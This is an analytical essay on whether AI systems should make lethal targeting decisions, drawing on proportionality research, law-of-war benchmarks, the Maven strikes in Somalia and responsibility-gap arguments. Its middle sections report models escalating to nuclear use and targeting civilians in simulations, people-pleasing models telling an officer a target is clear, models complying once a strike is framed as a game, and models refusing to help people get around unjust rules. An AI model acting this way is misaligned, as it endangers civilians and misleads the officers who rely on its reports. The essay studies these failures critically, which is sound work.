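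In place of the missing unit, the law uses the standard of what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. That works best if reasonable commanders roughly agree, and an experiment by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, *Unreliable Protection* (2020), suggests that they may not. The study surveyed 289 academic experts in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries and 234 military officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, where Sulitzeanu-Kenan was a researcher. The researchers checked whether answers matched one another, changed with the relevant facts, and resisted bias. Experts and officers did well at responding to the relevant facts, and laypeople did not. However, *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, describes wide disagreement among experts over how many civilians an attack may kill, and expresses doubt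 that they can offer practical guidance.

Given this disagreement, defenders of human judgement cannot claim that trained people share a reliable sense of what is excessive, and engineers have no agreed answers to train a model on. They could average the experts' figures, but there is no particular reason to think an average of conflicting moral opinions would be right. The follow-up proposes turning to virtue ethics, which looks at the character of the person deciding. On that view, what matters is whether a conscientious commander weighed the deaths in earnest, which no score records.

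### The white van

Santoro (2026), writing for the Modern War Institute, makes the best case that software can take in the particular case. Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, imagines a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van but little else is known. Any white van could be harmless or carrying explosives, so the people watching have to rely on context, such as how the van moves, when it appears, how near it comes to known threats and whether it departs from local habits.

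Santoro disputes the usual view that this kind of reading must stay with people because nobody can codify it. If the cues are systematic enough to guide a person, Santoro argues, then engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the person is relying on intuition while stressed and short of sleep, which is a poor basis for a decision to kill.

Santoro anticipates the objection that combat is too varied for any training data to cover, and answers that a situation too strange for a model trained on extensive operational data will probably also be too strange for one tired operator with only seconds to decide. Santoro concludes that people should exercise most of their control earlier, when they design the system.

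The dilemma works well against the idea that experienced soldiers have a sense no machine could acquire. It is less convincing about what the cues include, because a cue can guide a person without appearing in any data set. A soldier who hears wedding music from the next street has an explanation for six white vans, even if no engineer thought to record music. A person in a strange situation may also telephone the village elder or let the van pass instead of classifying it. Designers can give software similar options, including holding fire when the input looks unlike its training data, but its safety then depends on how well it recognises unfamiliar input. Santoro's argument concerns an operator who has no more information than the system and no time to get any. It is much weaker when the operator has ten minutes and a radio.

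Santoro also leaves the moral weighing to people, who must set the balance between missed threats and dead civilians through doctrine, law and political accountability. On this account the model only applies that balance consistently, and a soldier like Orwell would count as a source of inconsistency.

### A platoon whose information all agreed

Ramos knows how badly human judgement can fail. In August 2009 his Rangers were twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Intercepted radio traffic indicated the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a bullet and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

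Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them, at least in close combat on the ground. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes. Yet Santoro could cite the same episode, because an experienced leader with elite troops, air support and a clear view of the context made the kind of error that Santoro expects from people under pressure. Ramos grants that the outcome might have been different if software had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions.

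However, a program that acts when its sources agree would also have fired if given only the intercepts and the two sightings. Those sources may have been less independent than they looked, since men who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to see movement as hostile. A feed showing where every Ranger stood could have contradicted them, but a human leader could have used that feed just as well as a machine. The case is therefore better evidence of the effects of missing information than of whether people or software make better decisions.

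It better supports another of Ramos's concerns. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. That did not heal the wounded men, but they and the army knew who had made the decision and could ask him why.

Ramos limits his claim to ground combat among civilians and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. Philosophers who disagree about much else have reached similar positions. *Robots and respect* judges that using such weapons against infantry or insurgents in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future, but finds no proof that they are inherently incapable of telling targets from civilians. *A case for "killer robots"* cites a proposal by Burri (2018) that a conscientious commander should use them only where they can identify conditions sufficient to make killing permissible. A weapon confined in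 this way does not need to understand a child by a road, as long as the commander is right that no children are there.

### What language models change

Language models can take at least some context into account, so it is no longer reasonable, as it was in 2015, to picture a weapon's software as a list of instructions. Given a written description of the crouching child, a model can produce a list of innocent explanations, a question about whether the road is near a school and a recommendation to look again. It can do this in ordinary words, without anyone having written a rule for children by roads.

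Armed forces have begun to depend on this ability. *LegAId*, a University of Amsterdam research project on AI legal assistants, notes that the US military requires its officers to use a platform called GenAI.mil and that the Dutch have their own model, DefGPT. It predicts that commanders will ask such systems for legal assessments of planned operations.

Researchers have tested how well models recall and apply the law of war, and the results depend heavily on the kind of question. Models do best when a request is plainly unlawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment that gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and the best refused over 98 per cent.

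Language models also score well on questions about the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scored highest, at 95.4 per cent, and the weakest model scored 81.1 per cent. One question describes a strike likely to kill 15 civilians for a "significant" advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. This answer restates the rule, so a model can choose it without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

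Applying the law is harder. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned real conflicts since 1945 into 136 anonymised scenarios and asked nine models what to do. Some scenarios involved human shields or military targets beside protected buildings. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of the decisions where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent, and the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, in 31.0 per cent. Compressing that model to run faster on a portable computer cut its score to 7.5 per cent. Most violations occurred because the model did not detect that a limit applied. Disproportionate force was the most common type, at 38 per cent of all violations, and even the leading models sometimes got proportionality wrong when several objectives competed. Letting models reason step by step before answering reduced violations.

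A model's conduct can also get worse as a crisis goes on. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had three models play nations in 90 simulated crises, each lasting several turns. All three chose some civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90. Across the models, the average simulated civilian toll accepted per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These were general-purpose models not adapted for military use, and newer ones would probably do better.

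Higher scores would still leave open what the tests measure. To grade proportionality, Li and colleagues had three experts in military law write a checklist, based on past cases, for comparing expected advantage with expected harm. Three language models, all among the nine being tested, then applied the checklist. This makes the grading consistent, but it assumes that written criteria can capture proportionality, which is the point in dispute. A score of 92 per cent measures agreement with this particular checklist, and another panel might have written a different one, given how widely the experts in the Israeli study disagreed.

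Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a scholar of international law, make a more practical objection in *Testing the Limits* (2026). They argue that a model's answers in a quiet test reveal little about what will happen when officers must get through thousands of its outputs under orders and with little time. They would test the model, the data, the screen, the officers and the pace of work together. They add that leading AI companies leave the law of war out of the safety tests they use to decide whether a model is fit to sell.

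Some of the older objections still apply. A language model can fluently discuss the value of a launcher and the lives in a farmhouse, but it can weigh one against the other only by drawing on what it has absorbed from other people's writing or what its makers have trained into it. It might recommend sparing Orwell's soldier if asked, though the army that bought it may well have tuned it not to. Language models also have a known weakness in recognizing when a rule should give way. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd.

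A model's reading of the context can also be skewed toward what the user wants to hear. Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, told Stories of Purpose that many models tend to be people-pleasers. In the article's hypothetical example, a model tells an officer that a target is clear of civilians, as the officer had hoped, when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. A fluent paragraph on the gravity of the strike could make the mistake harder to catch, because the officer would think someone had already weighed the decision.

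## Whether machines would cause fewer wrongful deaths

Software might wrongly kill fewer people than the soldiers it replaces, even if it cannot judge a case as a wise person would. Those who defend machine decisions on this ground care less about the reasons behind a strike than about who survives it. Their argument depends on evidence about how often people and machines get such decisions wrong.

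### Soldiers without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known advocate of the view that machines would cause fewer wrongful deaths. He set it out in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* and in a 2009 book, and acknowledged in a later essay that the US Army Research Office paid for part of the work. Arkin argues that engineers can design robots for combat, which evolution did not prepare people for. A robot feels no fear, frustration or desire for revenge. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can wait to see whether a suspicious person shoots first, which a soldier can do only by risking death.

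Arkin also hopes that robots will avoid "scenario fulfilment", people's tendency to absorb new information more easily when it fits their existing beliefs. Ramos's snipers, who saw movement after hearing that the enemy was closing in, may have made this mistake. Arkin expects that robots will eventually follow the laws of war better than most soldiers do.

Arkin used a US military survey from the Iraq war as evidence of how soldiers behave. *Ethical Killing Machines*, a Slashdot post by ubermiester, quotes the New York Times on the survey's results. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines said troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent said troops should treat all civilians as insurgents.

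Those answers are alarming, but they record attitudes and cannot show how many wrongful deaths anger or contempt caused. Many such deaths have other causes. The analysts who mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a supply directorate used bad maps, and a machine with the same maps could have chosen the same building.

Anger can also affect a machine's decisions through the people who set it up. A commander who has just lost ten soldiers might lower the threshold for a strike from 0.9 to 0.5. The software would apply the new threshold to every target, whereas a human crew might object. Soldiers have sometimes disobeyed orders for a greater good, and removing their emotions from the decision removes some of the motives for such disobedience.

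### The ethical governor

Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", a final check between the decision to fire and the weapon. The name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines from running too fast. Designers write constraints as logical statements. Some are prohibitions from the laws of war, such as a ban on attacking a working hospital. Others come from the mission's orders and specify what the robot is there to attack.

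Suppose the robot's targeting software proposes a missile strike on the truck beside the farmhouse. The governor collects the available evidence, including the truck's label, its position and what stands near it, and checks it against each prohibition. It permits the strike only if the strike would break no prohibition and an order calls for attacking this kind of target.

The governor then estimates the civilian harm from different combinations of weapon and aim point. It blocks firing by default and allows it only if a combination would destroy the truck without exceeding the harm its designers permit for a target of that importance. This last step needs the same disputed rule for weighing lives against military advantage as any other program for proportionality.

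The design also assumes that the robot can correctly identify the people its rules refer to. A governor can apply "do not attack civilians" perfectly and still permit an attack on a farmer the sensors have labelled a fighter. In the imagined district where a classifier flagged 495 civilians and 90 fighters, a governor relying on the same flags would permit attacks on all 495 civilians.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, looks only for enemy radar signals. It flies over an area until it detects one, then crashes into the source. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a committee of the British Parliament, Enemark points out that the Harpy's makers limited its flying time and area, but apparently did not design it to call off the attack if people come near the radar. A rule to spare bystanders would achieve nothing unless the weapon could also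 detect them.

However, a governor could prevent some wrongful deaths without replacing anyone. Engineers could place it between an officer's order and the weapon, so that it would block a strike on the recorded position of a hospital even after a person had approved it. Since such a governor could only block attacks, its own mistakes would be to block lawful ones. Arkin's best idea is therefore compatible with keeping a person in charge, provided that officers do not start approving doubtful targets because they expect the governor to catch their errors.

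### Whom better results would persuade

Enemark divides the debate over autonomous weapons into two camps. Outcome-focused writers ask whether humans or machines would cause fewer unjust harms, and so tend to be more open to letting machines decide. Agency-focused writers hold that only human beings can make moral decisions. A sound demonstration that machines wrongly kill fewer people would largely settle the matter for the first camp but not for the second, because even a machine with a perfect record would have sorted shapes and signals without judging who was carrying a rifle or why.

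Enemark takes the second position and recommends that the British government reserve moral decisions for people. *Robots and respect* follows two rounds of Arkin's dispute with his critics. It concludes that the philosophical case against the weapons is weaker than many critics suppose but still strong enough to support a ban. The two camps overlap somewhat, since even Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that using such weapons could be justified if they made far fewer mistakes.

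Even people who care only about outcomes have to decide which outcomes to count. Enemark warns that machines might reduce unjust harm in each incident and still increase it overall, if they speed up fighting beyond human comprehension and make wars escalate. A simple formula shows how this could happen:

wrongful deaths = attacks × share of attacks that are wrongful × deaths per wrongful attack.

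Suppose an air force makes 100 attacks a month, 10 per cent of them are wrongful, and each wrongful attack kills two people. That is 20 wrongful deaths a month. New software then halves the share of wrongful attacks to 5 per cent, but its speed lets the air force make 400 attacks a month. Wrongful deaths rise to 40 a month, even though each attack is less likely to be wrongful. A defender of the software could reply that the extra attacks destroy launchers that would have killed other people, or that they shorten the war. Both claims could be true, but each needs separate evidence.

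Enemark also objects to measuring machines against the worst human conduct. If soldiers behaved worse in future, the same standard would excuse worse machines. The objection is fair when applied to what armies should aim for, but an army deciding whether to use a system still needs to know how that system compares with its current soldiers.

### American strikes in Somalia

Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes, has come closest to measuring the effects of AI in a real campaign. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), its November 2026 investigation with The Intercept, found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

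Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle, a base used by US special forces in Somalia, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the strikes that Airwars had attributed to American forces in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The first three columns of figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the investigation, and the last is calculated from them by division.

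| Period | Alleged US strikes | Civilians killed (minimum) | Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before Maven | 64 | 25 | about 1 in 7 | 0.39 |
| Two years after | 153 | 79 | more than 1 in 5 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, roughly 35 more than before. The higher toll per strike accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of harmful strikes rose from 1 in 7 (about 9 of 64) to 1 in 5 (about 31 of 153), but with numbers this small, chance alone could produce such a difference.

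The counts are uncertain. Airwars gathers local reports and rates them as "fair" when at least two credible sources report the harm and American action nearby was likely or confirmed. By that standard, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths for the whole campaign at 91 to 167, while US forces admit to five. The study's two periods total at least 104 deaths, more than the lower figure for the whole campaign, so the study probably includes some weaker reports. The official figures are no more reliable. In early 2020 the US command for Africa acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids, according to The Intercept (2020).

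Several other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration relaxed the rule that American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the armed forces relied more on private contractors.

The surge in strikes began with that declaration, eight months before Maven arrived. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in the remaining nine months of 2017 and 47 in all of 2018. Both figures average just under four a month, so the pace barely changed in Maven's first year. It rose sharply in early 2019, with 24 strikes in two months. The timing suggests that the new rules contributed more to the first surge than the software did.

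Maven may also have worked too poorly at first to have much effect. The analysts in Somalia soon stopped using its flickering first version. According to Bot Mutiny, early models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish from a large sample what part the technology played in civilian harm. The study therefore does not support the claim that Maven protected civilians, but it also cannot show that Maven caused civilian deaths.

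Evidence that AI support has reduced civilian deaths is even harder to find. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy secretary of defence, has said that AI can improve the quality and accuracy of commanders' decisions. Both are interested parties, and there appears to be no public count of civilian deaths before and after the adoption of AI to support their claims.

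AI could plausibly prevent some wrongful deaths. Software that can spot a vehicle human observers missed, as Maven did at Barisha, could also spot a family they missed. But a strike called off because of such a warning leaves no damage for monitoring groups to investigate, so armed forces would have to publish their own records to get credit for it. Until they do, the public evidence will show the harm AI does more clearly than the harm it prevents.

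### Language models in simulated crises

The software in Somalia recognised objects, but language models can also recommend what a commander should do, and researchers can test them in simulated wars. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an influential early experiment in which several models played eight countries through a 14-day crisis. Each day they chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to war. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, and none calmed the crisis over the course of a game.

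Later models behaved just as aggressively in a nuclear game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Each model played a side only 14 times, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 is three games.

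All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation randomly turned some moves into more violent ones to imitate accidents. The models never used any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne could not completely isolate the effect of deadlines, because the scenarios with them also differed in other ways. Still, the result counts against the assumption that a player without fear will be restrained. Arkin sees a robot's indifference to its own survival as an advantage because a frightened soldier may shoot too soon, but in a nuclear crisis, fear of annihilation helps to hold leaders back.

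Drinkall's crisis simulations bear more directly on wrongful killing. Models breached the rule of distinction by choosing civilian objects as targets at rates that ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent, depending on the model. An army's choice of supplier could therefore affect how many civilians it puts at risk. However, Drinkall did not include human players or set out to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

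Two studies compare models with people. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, on four exercises that groups of business students in the United States had already played. The exercises were about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire, and the models received the same briefings and list of actions as the students.

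The models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, depending on the model, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, and the students' choices were not necessarily good ones. Both the students and the models moved to harsher actions in the second round.

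The models in this study mostly gave stability and cooperation as reasons for their choices, even though versions from the same three families had readily used nuclear weapons in Payne's game. The set-up evidently matters a great deal. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. In that game only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins at once.

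A simulation of this kind can show that a model is capable of recommending something terrible, which is useful to know before an army buys it, but not how often the model would do so in a headquarters, where the options are not a fixed list and staff can argue with the recommendation. Most of these games also concern what governments do in a crisis, and a model that is reckless with nuclear threats might still be better than a tired analyst at telling a launcher from an irrigation pipe.

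### The comparison that is missing

A fair test would give people and software the same targeting cases, information and time, and count both wrongful strikes and missed targets. The researchers would need to know the right answer in each case. Records of past strikes are a poor source for this, because investigators have more reason to visit the places an air force hit than those it spared. A training ground with actors would be better, since the organisers would know whether each actor was carrying a rifle or a spade.

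A test comparing people with software would need a realistic proportion of fighters, because one in which half the people are fighters would make any classifier look safer than it would be in a farming district, where few are. Some cases should come from places unfamiliar to both the people and the software. Both should be able to hold fire and ask for another look, since forcing an immediate answer would remove one of the main advantages of a person with a radio. A third group should be people using the software, because a good analyst and a good program may work badly together.

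Researchers have carried out parts of such a test. The Pentagon compared Maven with human analysts only on recognising objects, which is one step in deciding whether an attack is lawful. Solopova and colleagues gave people and models the same information, but about diplomacy and disaster relief. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested people's judgements of proportionality but did not test software. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, the evaluation company Vals reported in November 2026 that current models regularly marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as military targets in simulated scenarios. An error rate for models alone cannot show whether soldiers would have done better.

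No published experiment appears to have compared soldiers and software on the same decisions about whom to attack. Arkin's prediction that machines will cause fewer wrongful deaths therefore remains untested, as does the opposite claim that people make safer decisions.

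## Who answers for a death, and what the person killed is owed

Responsibility and dignity are two reasons for wanting a human to make the decision to kill. Both would still hold if a fair test one day showed that software wrongly kills fewer people than soldiers do, because they concern what people who use force owe to those they kill and to the families left behind.

### Programmer, commander, machine

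In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. On this account, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts, deciding freely and having alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so a user who burns down a house with a candle that burns normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

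A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was, and steers accordingly. The rover then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command this, and the programmer wrote a sound program that acted on experience the rover gained on Mars. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. Society treats some losses as accidents and shares the cost, which is tolerable when a rover is lost but much less so when a family is killed in a farmhouse.

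Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies the problem to war. In its example, an aircraft run by advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned; it understands the situation and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who could be put on trial when the pilot is a machine.

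The programmer is an obvious candidate for blame, and would deserve it if negligent. But if the makers warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. A system that learns may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

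Armed forces generally prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely imprecise. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's order influences the choice without determining it. Sparrow thinks at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for a decision the machine made.

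The last candidate for punishment is the machine itself. An army could lock it up or scrap it, but Sparrow doubts that this would be punishment, because punishment has to make the offender suffer. The suffering must also be real enough that people would feel they had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a person, so sending it to war to spare human soldiers would only put a different kind of soldier at risk. *AI and the future of IR*, an article on moral agency in world politics, also finds that today's machines cannot bear moral duties, because they lack what it calls "reflexive autonomy". The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disagrees with Sparrow about punishment, but few people would want to tell a bereaved family that switching off a machine had punished the guilty party.

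Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make real choices in battle, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children are too young to bear the blame. An army that uses child soldiers or autonomous weapons either leaves nobody to answer for some deaths, which wrongs the dead, or blames an officer for what the officer could not control.

Sparrow holds that an army owes even its enemies someone who can answer for the decision to kill them, and that denying them this treats them like vermin. The relatives of those killed are entitled to know who was responsible and why it was done. War will always produce some accidents that are nobody's fault, but Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.

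### How much of the gap is real

Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow said in 2007 that the autonomous weapons of the time were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow concedes that the responsibility argument probably depends on a richer idea of autonomy than many planned weapons satisfy. For *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Jacobin asked Sparrow about a Russian drone that had reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians after finding its own way to the propane tanks at a service station. Sparrow was not sure the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen gas tanks as its target and launched it towards that service station. On that account, the people who sent it are responsible for the deaths, so there is no responsibility gap.

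The best reply to Sparrow concerns weapons that really are unpredictable. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), points out that the law requires commanders to foresee, within reason, what their weapons will do. If nobody can reliably understand how a system will behave in a certain setting, using it there is already wrong, and whoever authorises it is to blame. Sparrow's argument treats unpredictability as an excuse for the commander, but on this view it is the reason the commander is at fault. The officer who launched Sparrow's aircraft chose to arm a machine that might decide prisoners were too burdensome to keep, even without choosing to bomb them. Filler concludes that any gap in responsibility comes from the choices of institutions and is not inherent in the technology.

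This reply is weaker when everyone has been careful. Suppose an army tests a system thoroughly, finds that 1 per cent of its strikes are wrongful, and uses it only in conditions like those of the test. Over 2,000 strikes, about 20 will be wrongful. The commander knew this, and can explain to the families why the army accepted that rate. A soldier who hit the wrong house could also say what he thought he saw. Nobody can give these families that kind of explanation, because no person judged that their house should be hit.

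Software can leave a better record than a frightened soldier's memory. Filler notes that a log may show which information the system used and which options it rejected, but distinguishes this traceability from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the outcome. An investigator might learn from a log that the software mistook an irrigation pipe for a launcher, but a person would still have to justify relying on that software in a farming district.

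Some apparent gaps in responsibility are failures of investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out afterwards who was responsible. If an engineer concealed a fault and nobody finds the email that shows it, someone is to blame even though the inquiry names no one. Better records and independent investigators would help in such cases, but not when nobody was at fault for the death.

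### Sharing the blame

Sparrow looks for one person to bear all the responsibility, but armies are used to dividing it. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the problem can be solved within the chain of command. Filler gives the example of a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The navy relieves her of command anyway, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. Sparrow's complaint about unfairness is weaker here, because losing a command is much less severe than going to prison and officers know the terms when they take the job.

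Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute, would extend blame beyond the chain of command. Military justice distinguishes an honest mistake from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. A soldier who fires on a van full of civilians after misreading ambiguous signs faces different consequences from one who fires recklessly. Santoro proposes grading the fault of engineers, buyers, testers and senior leaders in the same way.

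Suppose the software labels the farmer's truck a launcher and a missile kills him. An engineer who knew that the model confused pipes with launchers, and kept quiet, bears a heavy share of the blame. So does a procurement officer who skipped the trials, or a commander who moved a system tested in the desert to farmland without testing it again. If all of them followed sound procedures, they may bear little or no blame. This is a sensible way to divide the blame, but it requires new law. A civilian engineer at a software company does not normally come before a military court, and war crimes trials generally require proof of intent or knowledge, which is hard to establish when twenty people each made a small mistake.

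*Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* proposes filling the remaining gap in responsibility with an oversight body that accepts responsibility in advance for the machine's part. The paper deals with the use of AI in decisions to go to war, where the software is opaque and so many people contribute that nobody can fairly bear the whole responsibility. The oversight body would give the families someone to question. But it would deserve its responsibility only if it could stop the system, because otherwise it would have no real decision to defend and would merely be a scapegoat.

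The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo doubts that any such arrangement is enough. In an interview reproduced in RIIAL's *IA y defensa, Taddeo*, she says that a state can make a general or a minister legally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, but that moral responsibility does not always follow. She is right about blame, because a law cannot make an innocent general morally guilty. But an innocent general can still owe the family of the person killed an explanation, an apology and compensation, much as a careful driver does after running over a child who dashed into the road.

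### The person nearest the button

In practice, the wrong person may take the blame, whereas the gap argument is that nobody will. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it, even when the operator had little control over what happened.

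Software that only recommends targets creates this danger too, because it always leaves the final decision to a person. Sparrow raised this problem in 2007 with the case of a fighter pilot whose computer interprets the radar and displays each aircraft as an icon marked friend or foe. If the computer marks a friendly aircraft as a foe and the pilot destroys it, the pilot has acted on the computer's judgement. Sparrow asks whether it is still right to hold the pilot responsible.

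Whether the pilot is at fault depends on what the pilot could have done. If the pilot had a second sensor and time to check it, ignoring it was a fault. If the icon was the only information and the other aircraft was seconds away, the pilot's approval changed little. An inquiry into only who pressed the button would treat both cases alike. It would also give the organisation a reason to keep a person at the button even when that person could not usefully intervene, because somebody outside headquarters would take the blame.

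Filler describes how the same systems can protect senior leaders. A leader may treat the software's output as moral cover, so that a killing seems technically authorised and nobody feels they chose it. Filler calls this a "moral car wash". Leaders can say they lacked the knowledge or control to prevent a mistake, which pushes the blame down to the operators. Pope Leo XIV similarly warned in his peace message for 2026 that political and military leaders were shedding responsibility as they delegated life-and-death decisions to machines.

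Claiming that a responsibility gap exists can itself help people escape responsibility. A minister who tells the public that nobody could have predicted what the algorithm would do is using Matthias's argument as an excuse. Filler's reply applies here too, since the minister could have refused to deploy an algorithm that nobody could predict.

### An answer to a person

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), Schwarz traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return. On this view, being responsible means answering to someone. It is a relation between persons, in which those who use force regard everyone it affects as human beings and not as data points. Schwarz would therefore find something missing even if a government tested its software, assigned legal duties to every engineer and officer, and paid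 compensation promptly.

Schwarz complains that research on the gap has turned into work on making systems comply with the law. Compliance matters, but a lawful act can still be wrong. An army that has met every requirement for "responsible AI" may also stop asking whether it should be fighting in this way. Schwarz wants armies to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to make the future more violent.

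Schwarz's account explains why the families of the dead often want more than money, though the history of a word cannot prove what people owe each other. Suppose that the farmer's widow receives the full legal compensation by bank transfer. The state has met its obligation, but no one has told her why her husband died or admitted that his death was wrong. An official could do both, even after a strike in which software chose the target. Schwarz's demand would be harder to meet before the strike, when somebody would have to regard the farmer as a person while he appeared only as a label on a screen.

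### Death by algorithm

Opponents of autonomous weapons express a similar demand in terms of dignity. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) lists Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns among those who have made the argument, and Dieter Birnbacher and Ariadna Pop among its critics.

Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that software treats a person as a target and not as a complete and unique human being. It compares measurements of the person with a profile and attacks if they match. Nothing else about the person can affect the outcome, and the person has no one to appeal to. A human attacker might refuse to listen, but might also relent, as Orwell did when he saw a man holding up his trousers. Asaro argues for something like a right to a fair hearing. In his view, a killing is legitimate only if a human being has considered the evidence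 in that case, understood what taking a life means, and decided that it was justified. Otherwise he considers the killing arbitrary, even if the software picked the right person.

*Robots and respect* finds a deeper basis for these claims in the work of the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that even in war, whatever people do to others intentionally must be aimed at them as subjects and express an attitude to them, not just to the situation. This is possible even while shooting at someone. A soldier who fires at a machine-gunner is responding to what the gunner is doing, and one who would stop if the gunner raised his hands recognises that the gunner has rights. On this view, distinction and proportionality are ways of respecting people as well as limiting deaths. If a machine decides whom to attack, nobody responds to the person killed as a subject.

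### Artillery, mines and the more accurate weapon

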